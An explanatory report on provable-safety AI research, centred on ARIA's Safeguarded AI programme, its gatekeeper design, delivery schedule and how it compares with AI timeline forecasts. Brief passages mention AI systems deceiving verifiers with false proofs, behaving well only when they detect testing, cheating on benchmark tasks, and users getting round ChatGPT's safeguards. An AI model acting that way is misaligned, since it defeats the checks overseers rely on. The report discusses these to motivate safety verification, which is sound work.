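# Provable-safety research schedules and short AI timelines

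## What do provable-safety programmes set out to build?

Provable safety is a branch of AI safety research that takes its standard of evidence from engineering. Before a nuclear plant runs, its operator has to show that the chance of a dangerous failure is below an agreed figure. Provable-safety researchers want a similar rule for advanced AI, under which a system may act only where a computer-checked mathematical proof bounds the harm it could do. The UK's main effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research.

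*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave a common name and structure to versions of this idea that several groups were already pursuing. It defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee that outsiders can inspect. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all had their own agendas in this area. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, without committing anyone to fund it.

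### World model, specification, verifier

Every approach in the family has the same three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI system acts on, including what is uncertain about it. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which outcomes must not happen or how unlikely they must be. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the model.

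Provable-safety programmes include a world model because harm happens outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can only establish facts about a system's inputs and outputs, such as that an image classifier gives the same label when a few pixels change. A proof that an instruction to a power station won't cause a blackout needs equations for the station, the power lines and the weather, because all three affect the outcome.

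The definition sets a condition for each part. The specification has to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee, which may be a full proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. This last condition is the hardest to meet. It is trivial for a thermostat, but the world model for an assistant that talks to people seems to need a model of people. The paper's solution is to list everything a person might do and require the specification to hold in every case.

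They also grade each part on a scale. World models run from none at all, through black-box simulators, to models that experts have fully audited and models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications run from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete statement of everything humans want, which seems more like a theoretical limit than a practical goal. Verifiers run from ad hoc tests, at level 1, to a proof short enough for a person to read, at level 10. Only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees they want.

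A gatekeeper combines all three parts and sits between an AI system and the world. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, describes how to build one largely out of AI. Some frontier models would work with human experts to write the world model and the specification, while others would search for proofs. Training would turn a powerful general model into a neural network that is easier to prove things about, and the gatekeeper would let that network operate only after a proof had passed the checker.

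A verifier can check the whole network once, before deployment, or check each action as the network proposes it. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) gives a small example of the second approach. An untrusted AI model proposes a sequence of actions for a battery, and a trusted verifier accepts the longest opening stretch that passes and leaves the remaining decisions to a conventional solver. One language model proposed actions that broke the battery's constraints in 98% of episodes. The verifier rejects every unsafe step, so the battery's safety does not depend on the quality of the language model's proposals.

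### A worked example: an electricity grid

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, uses the electricity grid to explain the approach. The grid is a fair example because its operators already work under hard rules. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists them: supply equals demand, flows stay within thermal and voltage limits, and the system remains stable when a credible fault occurs. The small grid described below is imaginary, and its numbers only illustrate the steps.

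Ten generators deliver 100 megawatts (MW) each to meet a forecast demand of 1,000 MW. A neural network runs a bank of batteries, setting at the start of each hour how much power to sell and how much to hold in reserve. Selling more earns more, so training the network for profit pushes the reserve down.

The world model contains two kinds of uncertainty. Demand may be anywhere within 40 MW of the forecast, and the model assigns no probabilities within that range, which economists and computer scientists call Knightian uncertainty. A proof therefore has to hold for the worst value. The model does assign probabilities to generator failures: each generator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within the hour, independently of the others. A blackout occurs when lost generation plus extra demand exceeds the reserve.

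The specification reads: for every state *s* that the grid may be in at the start of the hour,

P(blackout within one hour | *s*) < 1/10,000.

This follows the pattern in Dalrymple's thesis, where a condition that holds at one time implies a bound on the probability of a later outcome.

A reserve of 140 MW provably meets the specification. It covers the loss of one generator (100 MW) together with the worst demand error (40 MW), so a blackout requires at least two generators to fail in the same hour. Ten generators make 45 pairs, and each pair fails together with a probability of at most one in a million, so the risk is at most 45 in a million, or about 1 in 22,000. A reserve of 139 MW would not meet the specification, because one failure at peak demand could cause a blackout, and the chance that at least one of the ten generators fails is about 1 in 100.

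The remaining step, and the hard one, is to show that the network always holds back 140 MW. Its inputs (demand, temperature, battery charge) vary continuously, so nobody can test them all. A proof search can divide the space of inputs into regions and calculate a lower bound on the reserve the network will set in each. If a bound is below 140 MW, the search splits that region and tries again. It stops when every region has a bound of at least 140 MW or when it finds an input that breaks the rule. A failing input goes back into training. If there is none, the list of regions and bounds, together with the arithmetic about generators, forms the proof certificate. Mathematicians call this method branch and bound, and Dalrymple includes it among the kinds of certificate the programme's proof language should support.

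A small, trusted program then checks the certificate by confirming that the regions leave no gap, recomputing each bound and redoing the arithmetic. If every check passes, the gatekeeper releases the controller. During operation, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the model and hands control to a simpler backup controller if demand strays 60 MW from the forecast. The backup is needed because disabling a controller in use can itself be dangerous, as Dalrymple and colleagues note of self-driving cars.

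A controller that only just met the hourly limit of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 58% chance of causing a blackout in a given year, because a year has 8,760 hours. The nuclear standards that Dalrymple cites often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 88 million per hour. To meet that standard, the imaginary grid would have to withstand three simultaneous failures and hold 340 MW in reserve. A verifier can certify a controller against either standard, but somebody has to choose which one to use, and the stricter one leaves more battery capacity idle.

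### What the guarantee covers

The certificate establishes a fact about the model grid. It carries over to the real grid only as far as the two match.

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, reported fast voltage increases and generators disconnecting in a cascade. In its press briefing, ENTSO-E described the event as the first ever blackout from overvoltage. The imaginary model has no voltages in it and treats generator failures as independent, so its proof would have been flawless and the blackout would still have happened. A competent engineer would include voltage in the model, but a mechanism that nobody has seen yet is more worrying because nobody would know to include it.

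Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify this kind of error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each time step, a system proven to meet its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and each step is a minute, that probability over an hour is about 0.994. This leaves room for a 0.6% chance that the model fails, which is sixty times the blackout risk that the specification allows. Unless the model is far more reliable than that, much of the precision in the proof is wasted. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. Whether anyone can write an adequate model for settings messier than a grid is disputed.

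### Why the AI that finds the proof need not be trustworthy

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take a while, but anyone can confirm 89 × 97 in a few seconds without trusting whoever supplied the answer. Proof certificates extend this to arguments of any length. The AI finds a proof and supplies enough detail for a simple program to check each step. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, such a checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the AI system. A deceptive AI gains nothing by submitting a false proof, because the checker rejects it.

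In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the Lyapunov function as the classic case. This is a quantity, somewhat like energy, that falls as a system moves and so shows that the system will settle down. Finding one by hand for a complicated machine may be hopeless, but checking that a proposed one keeps falling is much easier. Engineers can now train a neural network to propose one.

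In this arrangement, as Ammann writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit. A recipient also needs grounds to believe that the proof concerns the system actually running. Under the original plan, AI would also help draft the world models, and human reviewers would have to catch any convenient omissions in them, because no checker can.

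Developers mostly rely on testing instead. They ask a model a finite set of questions, sample its answers and release it if the share of unsafe ones is low enough. Dalrymple objects that passing such a test gives little confidence about questions outside it, although failing one proves there is a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

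To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a blackout is less than 1 in 10,000 per hour, the grid controller would need about 30,000 test hours without a blackout, or nearly three and a half years. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, whereas the proof covers every input in the modelled range. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof checker also gives AI models in training feedback that is harder to game, since passing a few test cases is not enough. Still, only measurement can show whether the world model fits the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding cheap evaluations alongside the ambitious proofs.

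### What has to exist before anyone can deploy one

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project under the ARIA programme, concerns the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries due to join Great Britain's power system over the next decade. AI could coordinate them, but the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting it. Getting from the toy model of ten generators to something those operators could use requires at least five products.

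| Product | Purpose | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling language | One notation for world models, specifications and proofs | Sample problems from real applications |
| Proof checker and surrounding software | Stores models, checks certificates, supports human review | A finished definition of the language |
| World models and specifications | Describe one particular grid or factory and the risk its users accept | The language, working software, data and domain experts |
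| Trained controllers | Do the job and carry a certificate | A world model, a specification and a checker |
| Pilot users | Run a controller in real operations | All of the above, and a reason to prefer it to ordinary AI |

ARIA originally divided this work into tooling, machine-learning and applications strands. (These plain names avoid confusion, because the official label "TA2" meant machine learning until 2025 and has meant applications since May 2026.) ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, describes the hand-overs between them. The machine-learning organisation approves the software requirements. Theorists deliver a full definition of the language to the software teams, and a delay at this step would delay almost everything after it. The software teams build the tools, then pass the code to the machine-learning organisation to maintain. Meanwhile, ARIA narrows the applications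 to between two and four, and each remaining team delivers a product or a pilot.

Some steps in the chain can overlap. Dalrymple moved the first applications work from last place to second after outside experts warned that the builders needed to know early what users wanted, and the plan had application teams drafting models by hand before the tools existed. SAGEflex does part of this work by supplying test problems and requirements for the gatekeeper. The chain is also shorter for software than for power grids. When an AI translates a program from C into Rust, the world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' account amounts to the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, so it doesn't have to include physical conditions such as the weather.

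Timing matters because a gatekeeper is supposed to govern how people first use powerful AI. If it arrives after those systems are deployed, it can only try to displace habits and products that developed without it. The programme has already met a version of this problem. On its current page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA concedes that AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

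## What dates did the early plans set?

Safeguarded AI grew out of an earlier plan. Dalrymple posted an early draft of it, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022 on an online forum where he writes as davidad. The draft had no timetable. A rough roadmap followed in 2023 and an order of funding in 2024. Delivery months, running to the end of 2027, did not appear until April 2025.

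### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple wanted an AI system that could end the "acute risk period" without creating a worse danger. This period is roughly the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. The design separates three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do at once. One part builds a world model from scientific data and records what people want and want to avoid, another searches for plans that do well in that model, and a third acts in real time.

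The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- People and AI can together produce a world model that is accurate enough for the job and that human scientists still understand.
- A list of conditions that people can understand, stated in the terms of that model, is enough to make humanity's survival very likely.
- A proof-checking algorithm can put firm bounds on what a trained system will do in the model.
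- Training can produce capable systems that work within a time limit, so that they don't lock in their early choices for good.

Only the hypothesis about proof-checking includes a deadline, and it is loose. The method has to become feasible soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis proved false, this would become clear before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That's fair, but it doesn't address the case where all four hypotheses are true and the proofs arrive five years late. One commenter on the post, who had a rival plan, would have been surprised if AI took more than five years to surpass humans, and doubted that there was time even for something simpler.

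### The 2023 roadmap

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) explained the architecture to a wider audience and added a roadmap. Dalrymple proofread the post and wrote much of the annex containing the roadmap. The roadmap describes an ambitious case in which everything happens as fast as possible, so its early dates are closer to best cases than to forecasts.

| Stage | Target date | Content |
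|---|---|---|
| First research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and small experiments |
| First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects inside AI companies that need large amounts of computing |
| Commitments from AI labs | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal arrangement in which labs agree to invest more in the architecture |
| International consortium | 2029, with planning from 2024 | An international body that builds the system |

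The research projects were small enough for interns. One would teach a language model to write formal models. Researchers would collect many existing models in a formal language such as PRISM, which describes systems that involve chance, and have a language model translate each one into plain English. They would then train it on the same pairs in reverse, from English to the formal language. Another project would train a language model to guide the search inside verification software. Researchers would first train it to imitate the hand-written rules of thumb that guide this search, using records of what those rules did on many problems, and then reward it whenever the software solved a problem.

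The list also included the mathematics of a common modelling language and a toy demonstration called an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", which researchers would later apply to smart electricity grids. Infra-Bayesianism is a version of probability theory that uses sets of probability distributions rather than a single one. It can therefore handle Knightian uncertainty, such as uncertainty about demand on the grid.

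The later dates came more from politics than from engineering. Dalrymple thought the consortium had to be credibly in place by 2029, because otherwise people who want faster AI progress would see the plan as a slowdown. Getting the labs to commit was "the critical thing", and to do that Dalrymple wanted introductions to their chief executives, well-regarded allies inside the companies, and a public position paper with famous names on it.

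The roadmap ends where construction starts, so it gives a year for setting up the consortium but none for finishing the world model or the proof. Kolly and Segerie considered the plan impossible with the AI of 2023. They thought it would need systems very close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that it could fail quickly if AGI arrived sooner than expected. They were also unsure about the proofs. They reported that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that verification of systems that learn by trial and error still worked only in simple environments.

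### Which stages happened

In a later comment, written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, Segerie judged that the roadmap was on track in its non-technical parts and behind in its technical ones.

Of the research projects due in 2023, the common modelling language had a large team of mathematicians working on it for ARIA. Language models could already more or less write PRISM, and Segerie expected general progress to make them good enough at it without a dedicated project. The work on search rules and the toy demonstration had not happened.

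Segerie thought that ARIA's money had made the industry stage pointless and that the lab stage was almost complete. The evidence for the second claim was the ARIA programme, with Bengio as its scientific director, and a position paper by many authors. This reading is generous, because the roadmap defined the lab stage as an agreement among labs to invest more, and the position paper was only one of the preparations for it. Segerie names no lab that had agreed to anything. It seems more accurate to say that a public funder stepped in where the roadmap had expected companies, and that the commitment Dalrymple considered critical was still missing.

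Segerie found that international coordination for the consortium was an even bigger bottleneck than expected, and concluded that the plan would probably not be ready in time.

An early reader commented under the 2022 post that if the method worked at all, there should be a much smaller example of it working, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had one on a list of things to demonstrate. Segerie wrote that if such a demonstration was easy, somebody should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people would have learned something from the difficulty. The lack of prototypes was Segerie's main reason for not recommending more such programmes to policymakers.

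Perhaps nobody had ever defined the project properly. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism for six months under Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, didn't know what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Someone later pointed out in a reply that ARIA did ask, in a new funding call, for the gatekeeper to be tried in a video game.

### The original design of Safeguarded AI

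Dalrymple published the first version of the ARIA thesis in February 2024, and a month later added a note to the 2022 post saying that the thesis had largely replaced it. The thesis kept the central idea but no longer included the consortium as a dated stage. It also divided the work into strands, each meant to answer a particular objection.

The tooling strand required software that would let experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems. This was meant to answer some sceptics, who hold that nobody can state formally what safety means in the real world. The models also had to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model.

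Another objection is that a provably safe AI system would cost too much to compete. To answer it, the machine-learning strand had to produce a controller for an important and complex system, with a proven bound on its risk. The controller had to perform better than uncertified rivals and handle problems better. A demonstration in simulation would be enough.

The applications strand dealt with the worry that nobody would adopt such a system while ordinary AI was available. It had to end with an organisation running such a system in production.

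Dalrymple set a lower target for the programme as a whole. By its end, ARIA would show a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, with AI improving on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds. In the applications call of August 2024, Dalrymple described practical use by a real operator by 2028 as a stretch goal. Whether the programme looked likely to finish on time therefore depends partly on whether finishing means a proof of concept or a system in daily use.

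Even a successful demonstration would only have been a beginning. In its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), a notice to prospective machine-learning teams, ARIA described its work as fundamental research that might open new routes to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, or between 2027 and 2034 if counted from the notice's date.

The applications call required domains that science already understands, where the difficulty is the number of moving parts, and where users distrust AI because it's unreliable. Verified software fits this description very well, and Dalrymple called it highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. But the call left it out because ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible, and AI researchers already believed that verified software was possible and valuable. Dalrymple planned a separate call for it, so the programme's main schedule covered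 only physical systems such as grids, factories and hospitals.

### The order of funding

The thesis listed the funding calls in order: the theory of the modelling language, applications, machine learning, the software that implements the language (the "backend") and the interfaces for using it.

Dalrymple opened the theory call on 11 April 2024. The applications call followed on 7 August, with £5.4m for about ten teams. They were to study their users' needs and draft models by hand until March 2026. In October Dalrymple added a call for research on how groups of people should agree on specifications and acceptable risks, which the thesis had originally included in the machine-learning strand. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of that call, *ARIA*, lists a budget of £3.4m for two to six teams.

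The machine-learning strand then fell behind schedule. In August 2024 ARIA promised a first call "later this year". A later version of the same notice, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, gave the date as 2025. The call opened on 2 April 2025, after Dalrymple had offered £14.2m to the backend and interface teams that were supposed to follow it. The most likely reason is that the strand was hard to organise. When the thesis came out, Dalrymple was still working out the strand's structure, and one of the open questions he listed was whether the UK could attract strong enough people to run it.

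### The delivery dates of 2025

The April 2025 call for machine-learning proposals contained the first list of delivery dates for the rest of the programme. Dalrymple included the list so that applicants could plan their budgets around the other teams, and repeated it unchanged in June.

| Date | Milestone | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Machine-learning team signs off the initial requirements for the backend and the interfaces | Backend and interface teams |
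| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four | The application teams that go on to build products |
| September 2026 | Theorists hand over the full specification of the modelling, specification and proof language | Backend and interface teams |
| August or September 2027 | Backend and interface teams complete the implementation and hand over the code | Machine-learning organisation, which maintains it, and application teams |
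| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver deployable products or real pilots | Operators in each domain |

The machine-learning award itself was £18m, about 30% of the programme's £59m, and would run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. A single non-profit organisation in the UK would receive all of it and pursue four technical objectives together:

- **World modelling.** AI helps to turn human knowledge into a formal model that people can audit and that predicts the effects of an intervention.
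- **Coherent reasoning.** The system draws correct conclusions from the model at a reasonable cost. Exact calculation may be out of reach, so neural networks either approximate the answer or guide a conventional search towards it.
- **Safety verification.** The system checks whether an action or plan meets the specification, and rejects it if the estimated probability of a violation is too high.
- **Policy training.** The organisation trains controllers that do their task well and come with a safety guarantee over a limited period. Each has a backup controller with stronger guarantees.

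The roadmap listed training a neural network to guide a search as one of its intern projects for the third quarter of 2023. This task was also among the aims of an award due to start about two and a half years later.

In a later text of the thesis, Dalrymple also widened what would count as success, accepting methods from level 7 to level 9 on the scale of verifiers in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The strong guarantees begin at level 8. A level 7 system estimates probabilities and searches hard for the worst case, but offers no proven limit on its error after a given amount of computation. The change made the objective easier to reach by the end of 2027 but weakened the guarantee.

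Applicants could submit proposals of up to 50 pages, with up to 10 for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, including its legal form, board and security, and how it would keep its inventions from leaving the non-profit. They also had to find at least £3.6m from other sources. Dalrymple asked so much about the organisation because a method for building AI that provably does what a specification requires would work just as well with a malicious specification, so whoever held it would need unusually good security and governance. But the requirements meant that the recipient might well be a new institution, still hiring staff when other teams needed its decisions.

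### The critical path

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the end of the project. In Safeguarded AI, that chain ran from the theorists' language through the software to the pilots. The theorists had until September 2026, about 29 months after their call opened. The software teams then had 11 or 12 months to finish implementing the language, which left three or four months to finish the pilots.

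A team building the battery controller in the grid example would have had to use those months to finish its world model, obtain a certificate and run the controller with a grid operator. If the language had come three months late and the software teams had not made up the time, the tools would have been ready in November or December 2027, leaving almost no time for the pilots.

The contracts also left little time for delays. Dalrymple planned to fund the backend teams for 27 months from early June 2025, so their funding would end in early September 2027, just as their work was due. The interface teams would have had 30 months, until early December.

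Prototypes would have eased some of this pressure. The application teams chosen in July 2026 had about 17 months in all, and Dalrymple expected them to use early versions of the tools to write larger models than they could by hand. The interface teams were also supposed to produce frequent prototypes. A team can learn a lot from an unfinished tool about its users and about which parts of its model are wrong. Unfinished tools are less useful for certification, since a change in the meaning of the language can invalidate a proof written in it, and the team then has to translate its model and search for a proof again. One of the thesis's open questions is how each group could start early by using a preliminary version of whatever it was waiting for.

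The machine-learning organisation was a weaker point than the language because many other teams depended on it. It had to approve the software requirements in May 2026, about five months after it started. In June, ARIA would decide whether to keep funding the software teams, and would judge the backend teams on how well they had gathered those requirements. If the award had started three months late and delayed the approval equally, the approval would have come in August, after the decision that relied on it. The organisation also had to develop methods for training the controllers that the application teams would deploy, and take over the code in 2027.

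In April 2025 Dalrymple warned that ARIA might fund nobody if no proposal was convincing enough. This was sensible for an £18m award, but it meant that several groups of teams were planning around an organisation that might never exist. ARIA later cancelled this strand of Dalrymple's programme as part of a wider change of plan.

A late choice of applications would have shortened the time for pilots without delaying the language or the software. ARIA also risked choosing badly if it decided early, because in July 2026 the specification of the language would still be two months from completion, and ARIA would have had to guess which domains the language could describe well. The decision date had already moved once. In August 2024, Dalrymple expected to decide on the next phase in early 2026, around the time the first grants ended in March. Under the dates published in 2025, the chosen teams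 would have waited at least three months between phases.

### Faster AI in the 2025 plan

In the April 2025 call, Dalrymple asked applicants to think about AI progress. One of the five technical questions was how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work. Another was how their measures of success would change over the two years, through both that work and general improvements in AI, "assuming no slowdown". Applicants also had to propose a metric for each objective and establish a baseline with off-the-shelf tools.

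These were good questions for a funder to ask. Suppose a team aims to double the share of engineering documents that AI can turn into correct formal models, but commercial models double it anyway. The metric would improve as promised, though the grant would have achieved nothing. Something like this had already happened to the 2023 PRISM project, which Segerie no longer thought worth much effort because general progress would do the same work.

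Dalrymple published only one set of dates. The plan included no faster schedule in case automated research shortened the work on the language or the software, and no smaller product to deliver if powerful AI arrived before the end of 2027.

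## How soon is transformative AI expected?

Safeguarded AI's original schedule ended with pilots in late 2027. Several prominent forecasters now expect AI to match ordinary people at most mental work, or to replace human AI researchers, by about then. Others expect comparable milestones in the 2030s, and many researchers doubt that current methods will ever reach them.

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability rather than when it will be transformative, because an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution would take years longer to show up in statistics. The levels they choose differ a lot. AI that can replace a company's programmers may arrive well before AI that can replace its scientists, and factories, hospitals and regulators would need time to respond to either.

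### Forecasts from Google DeepMind's founders

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Digg reported the figures in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, a lower bar than matching the best experts.

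Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI more strictly and expects it later. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. Hassabis gave no probability. His definition requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he proposes an "Einstein test" for it, in which a system trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

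Both work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to discount their forecasts, though perhaps not by much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that whatever they promised within six months would have arrived in six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives a range of 2028 to 2035, although Todd derived the rule from much shorter predictions. Todd isn't a neutral judge either, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

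### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then improving itself to superintelligence during 2027. This timeline was faster than the authors' median forecasts, but close to what most of them considered the single most likely date.

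The group has since forecast three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This comes closest to transformative AI.

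| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (slightly stronger than Automated Coder) | Eli Lifland's median: 2030. The group's model: December 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029. Lifland's: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028. Lifland's: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
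| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | All the authors: between 35% and 65% before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's April dates are from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's are from the news report *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Lifland's forecasts moved later and then sharply earlier, so a plan based on them would have needed at least two changes in 20 months.

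The group also compares events with its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Some predictions had failed outright, including one that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

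The November forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This matters because the group is campaigning for one, through an international agreement it calls "Plan A". The forecasts describe how fast AI could arrive without such a slowdown and don't predict what governments and companies will do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

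Many forecasts start from a chart by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Dalrymple used METR's data to justify changing the plan of Safeguarded AI. The chart shows each model's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check.
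2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
3. The AI model attempts every task six times, and staff review suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
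5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The fitted curve has the form

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon measures difficulty and doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

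Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12.0 hours in METR's data, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months.

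The tasks no longer measure newer models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on the new version. The 12-hour figure is therefore a usable starting point for an extrapolation, but a low one for the best models of late 2026.

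The measurement is weakest for long tasks. The January 2026 version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People were timed completing only five of them, and METR (2026) acknowledged that it estimated the times for the other 26. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The people who set the times were also new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a nominal eight-hour task much faster.

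A more serious problem is that the horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it about 20 times higher for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times lower on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much wider gap in data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times Google's. Naam puts OpenAI's internal horizon at roughly 12 minutes.

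Redwood Research and Naam may disagree less than it seems, because Redwood Research uses a 50% success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks and four hours on office work, a factor of three. If success on office work falls more gradually as tasks get longer, with β at 0.5 instead of 1, the 80% horizons are three hours on METR's tasks and 15 minutes on office work, a factor of 12. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks couldn't be done at all, no model could reach 80% at any task length. So the 12 minutes probably exaggerate the weakness of the models, but they're still a reason for caution about leaving AI unsupervised.

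### What the trend implies if it continues

A forecaster has to choose a target to turn a time horizon into a date. One possible target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours on 20 February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, the horizon has to grow 167-fold, or double 7.4 times. At 129 days per doubling, this takes 952 days, so the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in September 2028.

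| Assumed doubling time | Date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 104 days | March 2028 |
| 129 days | September 2028 |
| 158 days | May 2029 |
| 7 months | June 2030 |
| 129 days at first, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | January 2028 |
| 129 days at first, with each doubling 10% longer than the last | Autumn 2029 |

The choice of task changes the date by about as much. With a doubling time of 129 days, the date is March 2027 if time horizons on the work that matters are 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. It is July 2030 if they are 33 times shorter, a figure that comes from applying Naam's ratio for 80% success to the 50% horizon.

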